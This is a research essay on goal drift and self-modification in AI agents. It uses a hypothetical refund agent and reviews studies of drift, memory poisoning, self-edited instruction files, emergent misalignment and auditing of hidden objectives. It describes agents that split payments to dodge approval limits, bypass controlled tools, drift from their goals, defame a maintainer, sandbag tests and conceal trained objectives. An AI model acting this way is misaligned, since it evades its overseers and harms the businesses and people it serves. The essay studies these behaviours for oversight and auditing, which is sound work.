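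The distinction makes sense for incident reports because the remedies differ. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Under this definition, an investigator doesn't have to determine the system's goals but still has to trace what prompted the action, which may also be difficult. For example, an angry customer who demands a refund without a receipt is not the operator and may not be an adversary. If the agent gives in, it acts uninstructed on a literal reading of the definition, even though the customer asked for the refund.

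### Two test cases

The refund agent's goal could change to keeping customers from leaving while its actions stay within its permissions. The returns policy lets it accept a claim without a photo if the customer's explanation is plausible, and it would now find nearly every explanation plausible. Each payment would be below 100 euros and go to a real customer with a real order.

An agent can break its limits while still serving its assigned goal. For example, a returns policy might entitle a customer to a 240-euro refund, while the agent's instructions require it to pass refunds above 100 euros to a clerk. If no clerk is on duty, the agent could split the refund into three payments that the payment service will accept. The customer would still receive the full amount.

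| Rule | Generous agent, within its permissions | Agent that splits a valid refund |
|---|---|---|
| Duties based on external effects | No new duty, since it still pays refunds to customers | No new duty, for the same reason |
| Limit enforced by the payment service | Every payment passes | Every payment passes, unless the service adds up payments for each order |
| Level of autonomy | Unchanged | Higher in practice than the shop intended, since the agent avoided an approval |
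| Control incident | Probably not | Yes, if the breach is significant |
| Goal-change category | Yes, if somebody can show the change | No |

An action-based rule therefore covers the agent that splits the refund, provided the rule applies to the combined effect of the payments. A category for goal change would not, because the agent is still trying to finish its assigned task. This is a considerable point in favour of the action-based view, since such an agent may do a lot of damage.

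The generous agent is much harder to catch because it takes only actions the shop authorised, and only the pattern across many cases is wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' survey of attacks on agents, which found that current defences don't prevent harm done entirely with legitimate permissions. They suggest that enforcement outside the model is meant to close this gap. But a payment service can't distinguish a deserved refund of 80 euros from an undeserved one, however strictly it enforces the limit.

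The definition of a control incident includes the words "implicit policies", so the shop could say that it implicitly expected the agent to be sceptical of weak claims. But to show that the agent had compromised this policy, the shop would have to establish what the agent's discretion was for and that the agent was using it for something else. That is very close to finding that the pursued goal had changed.

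A more promising idea, from Nannini and colleagues, is to set the amount of human oversight separately for each action. For example, a person would check a credit decision when the applicant's score is close to the cut-off. The shop could likewise send doubtful refund claims to a clerk. This works only if something other than the agent decides which claims are doubtful, since an agent that rates almost every story as plausible would send the clerk very few.

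The shop can also limit its losses without detecting the new aim, by capping total refunds at, say, 1,000 euros a day. A cap works equally well against errors, fraud and changed goals, and the payment service can enforce it. But it would also delay valid refunds after a faulty batch of products, and an agent that approves too many refunds could stay below it for months. Requiring a clerk to approve every claim without a photo would prevent more losses, but the clerk would then do much of the work the shop bought the agent to do.

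## Evidence on prompts, context and memory

The refund agent that finds nearly every excuse plausible is invented, but researchers have produced similar agents. Most of their experiments don't change the model's weights, and companies usually don't change them while an agent is in use either. The changes are therefore in the text the model receives (its instructions, the conversation so far or its notes from earlier sessions). The experiments measure what agents do, so they are evidence about pursued goals. In several of them, the agent's behaviour moves away from a stated goal that nobody has edited.

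### Drift within a single session

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent manages the firm's portfolio in steps of one quarter each, and its system prompt tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock suits only one goal, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is following.

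In some runs, the agent receives news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal but no orders to switch. In others, the system prompt contains instructions to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, such as by making money until the firm has a certain amount under management, and then return to cutting emissions.

Arike and colleagues use two scores, which both run from 0 to 1:

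- **Drift through action** is the share of the budget that goes into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
- **Drift through inaction** applies after a temporary goal. It is the share of the final portfolio still in the temporary goal's stocks, minus the same share in the undisturbed run. An agent that buys the right stocks but never sells the wrong ones scores zero for action and high for inaction.

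The study covered four models from 2024, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, with 20 random variations of each test. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents under pressure had action scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to make profits and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences saying this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model.

Temporary goals caused more drift, even with the stronger wording. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, with no outside pressure. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It showed slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions and none through action in 240 runs. The 100,000 tokens in the paper's abstract are how long this agent, the best tested, kept almost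 perfectly to its goal. Drift did not begin at any single length, and with weaker wording even Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a drift score above 0.9 under pressure to abandon profits.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions did not seem to be the cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. A refund agent in a very long session might stay generous because the session already contains many generous decisions.

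### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, all of these kept to the profit goal through 30 steps of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

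The newer models did much worse when they continued another model's run. Menon and colleagues gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and let it continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

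In a harder test, the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. A similar situation could arise if an online shop switched its refund agent to a better model halfway through a long case, since the new model would read everything the old one had done.

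In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. An event test based only on edits to the prompt would therefore report a change of goal here, although the agents' behaviour hardly changed, and would miss the ordinary cases of drift.

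It is unclear how far these results apply to other work. In a simulated emergency department, agents had to put insured patients first, despite pressure from staff messages and patient deaths to treat the sickest first. Most models resisted the pressure, and nearly all recovered from a drifted history. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler task may have helped. Their main takeover test also used a single run by GPT-4o mini, and every test offered a choice between just two goals, whereas most jobs are less clear-cut.

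### Drift towards what a model already values

Training may also influence the direction of drift. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. The rule was in an instruction file (AGENTS.md) that the software loads into the system prompt. The rule favoured one value over another, for example speed over security, while comments in the code supported the other value. The researchers ran each combination ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and searched the resulting code for breaches of the rule.

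GPT-5 mini drifted most. When its rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it broke the rule increasingly often, reaching 100% by the ninth task. There was no such trend when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke a rule against anonymising personal data after comments mentioning privacy, but almost never without those comments. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, exporting personal data without anonymising it after complaints in the comments that anonymisation reduced accuracy.

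Arike and colleagues had similarly noticed, while designing their messages, that appeals to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm swayed agents more than blunt demands did. A customer's hardship story may therefore be riskier for the refund agent than a customer's threats. Some of this drift is arguably welcome, since an agent that refuses to write passwords into source code does what most security teams would want. But the agent still departs from its stated goal, and an attacker who can add comments to the code could exploit the same tendency by inventing a security warning.

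Saebo and colleagues used small codebases and somewhat contrived rules, and all three of their value pairs involved privacy or security. Some breaches looked like failures to follow the rule rather than decisions to drop it. The instruction file stayed the same in every run, so the drift showed only in the agents' code and messages.

### When the goal was never written down

A business that never states its agent's goal precisely will find it hard to identify drift. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contacts. An agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Only 14 people met these conditions in the main test. A manager then asked six times for more recipients but never authorised an exception.

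When the prompt stated the three conditions, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt said only that the agent "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15, and in one run it emailed 220 people. The abstract reports 2 of 15 instead of 4, a figure from a milder version with three messages. Both sets of runs used the same model, deepseek-chat.

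The agent with the vague prompt didn't really depart from its stated goal, because emailing 220 contacts is a form of client communication. The firm's staff had a different goal in mind but hadn't stated it. An assessor can't establish that an agent has drifted from its goal unless that goal was stated precisely at approval.

Voroshilov also separates what agents look up from what they do. In all 15 runs with the conditions stated, the agent made at least one search that left out a condition, though it usually went no further. Such a search could be an early sign of drift or it could be harmless, since an agent may look at a longer list to explain to its manager why most people on it are ineligible.

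Instructions can also disappear during a session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software may compress the earlier part into a summary. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that the summary may omit a task requirement or a safety limit, causing the agent to drift even without an attacker. The refund agent's summary might keep "customer is owed 240 euros" but omit "ask a clerk above 100". The original prompt file would be intact, so an engineer would have to compare the summary with the conversation it replaced to find the omission.

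### Restoring the instructions but not the memory

Drift in a conversation normally ends with the session, but memory can carry it into later sessions. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five layers and rates how easily people can observe each one. The right-hand column shows how the layers apply to the refund agent.

| Layer | How visible it is | In the refund agent |
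|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Only through behaviour | The underlying model's general knowledge and abilities |
| Post-training alignment | Only through behaviour | Its habits of following instructions and refusing harmful requests |
| Self-narrative | High | The text describing the agent's role and manner |
| Memory | Medium | The note about receipts |
| Weight-level adaptation | Very low | Any fine-tuning on the agent's own conversations |

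Tallam argues that changes spread from one layer to another. If an agent edits its description of itself, it may start to notice and remember different things, and restoring the old description doesn't remove those memories. Tallam calls this a ratchet and measures it with a "hysteresis ratio", which is the drift that remains after the restoration divided by the drift before it. The ratio is 0 if the restoration removed all the drift and 1 if it removed none.

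In a small experiment, Tallam gave an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers. Simulated users repeatedly told the agent they valued speed, and the agent selected which of these exchanges to save in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the saved memories. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment, on scales from 1 to 7.

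| Description | Memory | Decisiveness | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Accumulated | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The ratio is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, so about two-thirds of the change remained. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary because it used one model family and five handmade tasks. A model from the same family also did the scoring.

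The experiment also lacked a control in which an agent accumulated memories under the original description, so it is unclear whether the edit mattered. An agent with the original, careful description might have stored the same requests for speed and become just as decisive. The memories also contained what users had asked for, so some of the remaining "drift" may be the agent respecting its users' preferences. The experiment shows that restoring an instruction file may not restore behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that a temporary edit has a lasting effect through memory.

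A second pilot compared 240 responses from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 without a model as judge. It measured how far each answer differed from the original agent's answer, and the ratios were between 0.78 and 0.95. But here the memory was a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, and almost any change to the input altered the wording substantially. Tallam acknowledges that this pilot cannot separate the lasting effect of memory from general sensitivity to context.

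Tallam notes in a plan for a larger study that, because the weights are frozen, an agent should behave as it did at the start if its original instructions are restored and its memory is cleared. The model then receives exactly the same input as before, so its behavior should match apart from random variation, as long as the developer hasn't changed the model. Drift through prompts and memory is therefore reversible in principle, but the shop would lose every useful note along with the harmful ones.

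### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a wider range of changes, including changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that produces an answer). They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent improves itself in a way that leads to unintended and harmful results.

| Route | What the researchers tested | Result |
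|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models that trained on tasks they had generated | Safety scores fell in every model |
| Memory | A coding agent with strategies from three rounds of past work | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools the agent made | Eight models that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average |
| Tools from outside | Six models reading software projects with hidden malicious code | The best model refused only 7.28% |
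| Workflow | A coding system after 20 rounds of optimisation | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The worst model made and reused unsafe tools in over 76% of cases, though the paper's introduction gives this figure for agents in general. Self-training also caused an agent that operates a computer to stop avoiding phishing websites.

Most of these results provide little evidence about goals. An agent that writes a tool with a security hole is careless, and one that accepts harmful requests more readily may be pursuing the same goal with less caution. The customer service results come much closer to showing a change in goals. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation with a service agent that kept memories, and gave it the same ten test queries every ten rounds. The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between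 rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

The agent's behaviour had shifted towards earning high ratings, sometimes at the company's expense, which fits the definition of a changed pursued goal, though a sceptic could still call it a mistaken inference about how to serve customers. The shift was also abrupt, so a monthly check could have missed several weeks of bad refunds. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model in one simulated setting with ten queries.

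A larger test used 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. With a misleading history in memory, seven models acted against the interests of users or companies in 71.8% of cases on average. Without that history, they never did. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand, so these percentages don't measure how often misleading memories arise.

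Later studies use stricter comparisons. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes tests that keep the model fixed and compare its safety before and after experience accumulates. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) pair each agent that can update itself with one that can't. The agents work as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, finances and health records. Both first carry out ordinary tasks, during which the self-updating agent may revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off updates and test both agents on tasks where the new habits could do harm.

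In the headline result, the self-updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their partners failed none. This contrast is partly due to the researchers searching for tests that the self-updating agent would fail and its partner would pass. Across all the versions they tried during the search, the self-updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and their partners 833 times (24%). This eight-percentage-point difference is a fairer measure of the effect, although it also comes from a search for failures. The partners' failure rate also means that many of the self-updating agents' failures had nothing to do with self-modification.

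Das and colleagues found that updated instructions often did harm through words such as "always", which turned a sensible shortcut for one task into a rule for every task. Memory updates tended to leave out when or to whom a fact applied. The refund agent's note about receipts has this fault.

### Agents that edit their own instruction files

Some agents already in use can rewrite their own standing instructions. OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal agent on one's own computer. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agent designs, OpenClaw keeps the agent's personality and behavioural guidelines in a file called SOUL.md and its accumulated knowledge in one called MEMORY.md. The software loads both plain-text files into the model's context at startup. An agent with permission to write to SOUL.md can therefore change the instructions for its own next session.

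OpenClaw's default file encourages the agent to edit it. One user's version asks the agent to tell the user about any change, then ends "This file is yours to evolve". Researchers who want a stable agent have tried to prevent such edits in two ways. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) denied its agents permission to write to their own SOUL.md. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) put "Don't modify this file. Read only." at the bottom of a similar file, just after a passage telling the agent to read and update its files. Of the two methods, only denying permission would stop an agent that ignored or misread its instructions.

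The most discussed case of possible self-editing comes from early 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) described the contribution as a minor potential performance improvement. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a social experiment.

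The operator published the agent's SOUL.md, a file that told the agent it was a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers whether the agent wrote any of the file itself. Some lines look like AI writing, while others contain very human spelling mistakes. The operator claimed not to know when those two headings had entered the file, and said the agent had spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for agents.

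Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. An earlier post on The Shamblog supports the first possibility with activity data showing that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Whether the agent rewrote its own instructions is a separate question. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent made some edits, but he gives no odds for this.

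So nobody has established that self-edited instructions caused the attack. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites Shambaugh as documenting "personality drift", a stronger claim than his own conclusion. Shambaugh had publicly asked for the file's edit history, which could have shown when each line appeared, but the operator supplied only a final version.

Even a complete history might not show that the agent had changed its goal. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and "Don't stand down" describes a way of working rather than a different outcome. The file's wording fits two accounts of the attack. A sceptic could say that it was a new and nasty way to get code accepted. A supporter of a goal-change category could answer that by then the agent was defending its reputation.

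### Signals in prompts and memory

The simplest signal is a hash of the instructions, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if even one character does. The refund agent's provider could record the hash at approval and compare it before every session. It would have to cover every file that the software loads into the prompt. An OpenClaw agent, for example, has eight such workspace files, including SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md. A new hash shows that the text has changed but not whether the change matters, since correcting a comma changes the hash just as replacing the goal does. An agent can also drift without any change in the hash, because the drifting agents in the trading and coding experiments had the same instructions throughout.

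An engineer can learn more from the saved copies of the memory that Nannini and colleagues recommend, because comparing them lets the engineer trace each new note to the conversation that produced it. In the simulated service agent, such a comparison might have led the engineer to the refund that earned the high rating. The agent must not be able to alter these records. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) includes tamper-evident logs, versioned policies and documented memory updates among the requirements for holding agents to account.

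A complete record of the notes can still be misleading. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that drift may go unnoticed even when a test records every update, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed. If the refund agent starts keeping only the notes that led to high ratings, each note may be accurate, but the collection may still make the agent more generous with refunds. The provider should therefore also save some of the experiences the agent did not keep.

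To learn what the notes do, somebody has to test the agent with and without them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports such a comparison, in which models gave substantially fewer unsafe answers to the same questions once the researchers removed the evolved memory. For a deployed agent, an empty memory is not always the best comparison, because the agent may also lose facts that it needs for its work. The memory from the day of approval is usually a better one. Combining old and new versions of the instructions and the memory gives four tests on the same fixed set of refund claims:

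| Instructions | Memory | What a change in the results would point to |
|---|---|---|
| From approval | From approval | Something outside both, such as an update to the underlying model |
| Current | From approval | Edits to the instructions |
| From approval | Current | The accumulated notes |
| Current | Current | The combined effect, as customers now experience it |

The provider should prevent the agent from storing anything during these tests, as Das and colleagues did, so that the tests don't change the agent. It should test each claim several times, because a model's answers vary. Some tests should begin with a long conversation already in the context, since short test cases would miss the kind of drift that Arike and Menon and their colleagues found.

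If the refund agent now approves many more claims without receipts, but returns to its old decisions when an engineer removes its note about them, the note caused the difference. Neither the hash nor the memory file shows how large and persistent the difference must be to count as a new goal.

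## Evidence on weights, tools and code

An engineer can open the refund agent's memory file and read the note about receipts. A change to the model's weights can't be read this way, because it appears only as slight differences in billions of numbers. Tools and code are much easier to inspect than weights, because they consist of text and other software has to run them.

### How weights change after release

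When a model's weights do change after release, it matters a lot who chooses the training data and who decides whether the result is an improvement.

In scheduled fine-tuning, people do both. A provider collects examples from use, trains the model a little further every month or so, and releases the new version if it passes the provider's tests. The refund agent's fine-tuning on highly rated conversations would work this way. In continual learning, the model trains on new material as it arrives, so customers may deal with a version that nobody has tested, even if the provider has documented the limits that the AI Act requires.

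A model can also write its own training data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present a method for this called SEAL. To learn the contents of a text passage, a SEAL model goes through four steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several "self-edits", usually lists of facts that follow from the passage.
2. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on each self-edit, storing the change in an adapter, a small set of extra weights.
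3. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that raised the score most.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Adding its self-edits to the training data raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of the fourth step raised it to 47.0%. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3%.

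In a separate test on visual puzzles, an even smaller model also chose its own training settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights. After reinforcement, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right training.

SEAL also shows a well-known problem with continual learning, called "catastrophic forgetting". As the model was updated on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. A refund agent that learned this way might learn the rules for a new product and get worse at applying the old ones, even though its goal had not changed.

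A SEAL model has considerable control over how it changes, but the researchers determined what counts as an improvement by supplying the questions and the reward. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could also write its own test questions, which would let it learn from material that has none. The model would then have some influence over how its success is measured. If the refund agent wrote both its training examples and its test, it could train itself to be generous and then pass a test that rewarded generosity.

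### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change more than people intended, even when they chose the data. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives an example from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning it on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

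Later studies disagree about how reliably this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including training that changes very few weights. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mainly at the largest sizes.

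*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between misalignment and good behaviour.

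Some of the disagreement is about measurement. A language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability, so the study pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports capability alongside misalignment.

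The effect is real, but a provider can't yet tell from a set of training data whether its model will show it. The damage also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This might eventually help providers choose what to test.

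Remedies for misalignment can make testing harder. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Dubiński and colleagues examined three remedies already in production. These reduced misalignment but made what remained depend on particular prompts, some of them entirely harmless, so a short standard test could easily miss it.

Earlier research summarised in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that small amounts of harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and Shao and colleagues saw safety scores fall in every model that trained on its own tasks. So even if the refund agent is fine-tuned on conversations that customers rated highly, which are much less alarming than insecure code, its provider should test the new version on more than refunds.

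None of this shows that a model acquired a new goal. A model that gives bad advice on many subjects has changed, but it may not be working towards any particular outcome. Most of these tests also score individual answers rather than the outcomes an agent produces over many cases.

### Comparing the weights before and after

The simplest check on weights is again a hash, which shows that the file has changed but not how the model's behaviour has changed. Converting the same model to a more compact format also changes the hash.

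The check has to cover every file that affects the model. SEAL stores its updates in adapters, so a hash of the main weights alone could stay the same while the agent's behaviour changed. Only someone who holds the files can compute the hash. If the refund agent runs on another company's servers, the shop and the provider have to trust the version number that company publishes.

An engineer with both the old and new versions of a model can run the same text through each and look for consistent differences in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent in 2025, and that the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

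Training on the same subject can have different effects on an agent's goal. Examples about doubtful claims could teach the refund agent either to reject them or to pay them. Comparing activations could help the provider see where to look, but the provider would still have to test how the agent decides.

The method may also work less well outside the laboratory. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning alters a small, fairly interpretable part of a model, so these changes may be easier to find than ones that build up more diffusely. For emergent misalignment, *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

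### Blind audits of models with something to hide

To test how well auditors can find a hidden objective, researchers have trained one into a model without telling the auditors what it is. In the best-known test, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, four human teams investigated such a model and three found its objective.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce a model like this. The hidden objective is to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first train the model on invented documents describing about 50 such biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then train it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to conceal that it does so.

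The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had not been trained to exploit them. It still exploited them. This is fairly good evidence of a general objective, because a model that had only learned separate habits would not be expected to show untrained behaviours such as adding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. The same idea could help a provider test whether an agent is pursuing a suspected goal, by checking whether its odd behaviour extends to new situations where that behaviour would serve the goal.

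After being trained to conceal its objective, the model almost never admitted to it, even when the AI system questioning it already knew what the objective was. The researchers found an internal feature, a recurring pattern in the activations, that was active when the model exploited a bias. But the feature was also active on chemistry terms, and they were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

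In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI systems investigated the original model in place of the human teams. A single AI auditor found the objective in 13% of attempts. When software combined the findings of many auditors, the rate rose to 42%. The auditors could also talk to the model, but Anthropic found that searching its training data and using tools to interpret its activations were key to success. Anthropic had used this test while developing the auditors, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model. A shop that rents a refund agent would normally have neither the training data nor the activations.

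*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An investigator based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful added tool generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue, and raised the rate to 58.0%.

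Tools that gave access to the activations had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and misread it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator received summaries that described this directly, but concluded that the model was trying to please the user.

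*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with hidden clinical biases. Access to the models' internals helped auditors find racial bias, but one method that used this access made age bias harder to find. Auditors who could only question the models did best on those whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

False alarms are another problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had to find models that deliberately underperformed in tests. The team could not reliably distinguish them from harmless models, some of which had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The exercise tested for hidden ability rather than hidden goals, but an auditor looking for a changed goal could also mistake a harmless quirk for evidence of one.

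If the refund agent's provider had a baseline, it would have an easier job than these auditors because it could check what had changed. None of the 13 set-ups in *AuditBench* let the investigator compare a model with its earlier version. The provider's job would also be easier because the agent presumably has not been trained to conceal anything. However, researchers deliberately gave all the *AuditBench* models something to find, so the success rates may not apply to a goal that developed by accident.

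### New tools and homemade functions

Some agents look up which tools are available while they work, instead of using a fixed list. Suppose the company that runs the shop's payment service adds a function for issuing gift vouchers, and the refund agent finds it and starts using it. The agent can now give away the shop's money in a way nobody at the shop approved, even though it has not modified itself and its goal is the same.

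An agent that can run code can also create tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose company requires it to send email through a controlled tool. The agent writes a helper function that sends messages without going through that tool. For the refund agent, the official tool might block messages to anyone except the customer and keep a copy of everything sent, while the agent's own function would do neither.

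As Kaptein and colleagues point out, the agent has altered its own capabilities in a way its designers did not anticipate. If it saves the function for later use, this is self-modification, but its goal could be unchanged. For example, the official tool may have been out of order, and the agent's goal may have been only to tell a customer that a refund was coming.

In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called this an emerging concern, because most agents in companies could not run code without restrictions. Coding agents often can, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that develops its own tools while working on a software problem.

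### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

An agent's scaffolding is the software around the model, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. Several research systems can rewrite nearly all of their own scaffolding. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, a coding agent that edits its entire codebase, and Gödel Agent, which alters its own program while running.

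The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from a theoretical machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system begins with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and programs it into a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code.

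After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the coding test SWE-bench, up from 20%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible and rather ordinary, such as adding a tool for editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. When the researchers used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 19% in the original scaffolding and 59.5% in the final version. Changes in scaffolding can therefore have a large effect on performance even when the weights stay the same.

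Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Hyperagents* by letting the system rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. The part of the agent that makes changes began with little more than the instruction to "modify any part of the codebase". During experiments, it added a lasting memory and a way to track the performance of different versions. These additions also helped when the researchers moved the system to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level maths problems.

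The agents' score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. In another task, the agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, which set an objective for another system without changing their own.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
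|---|---|---|
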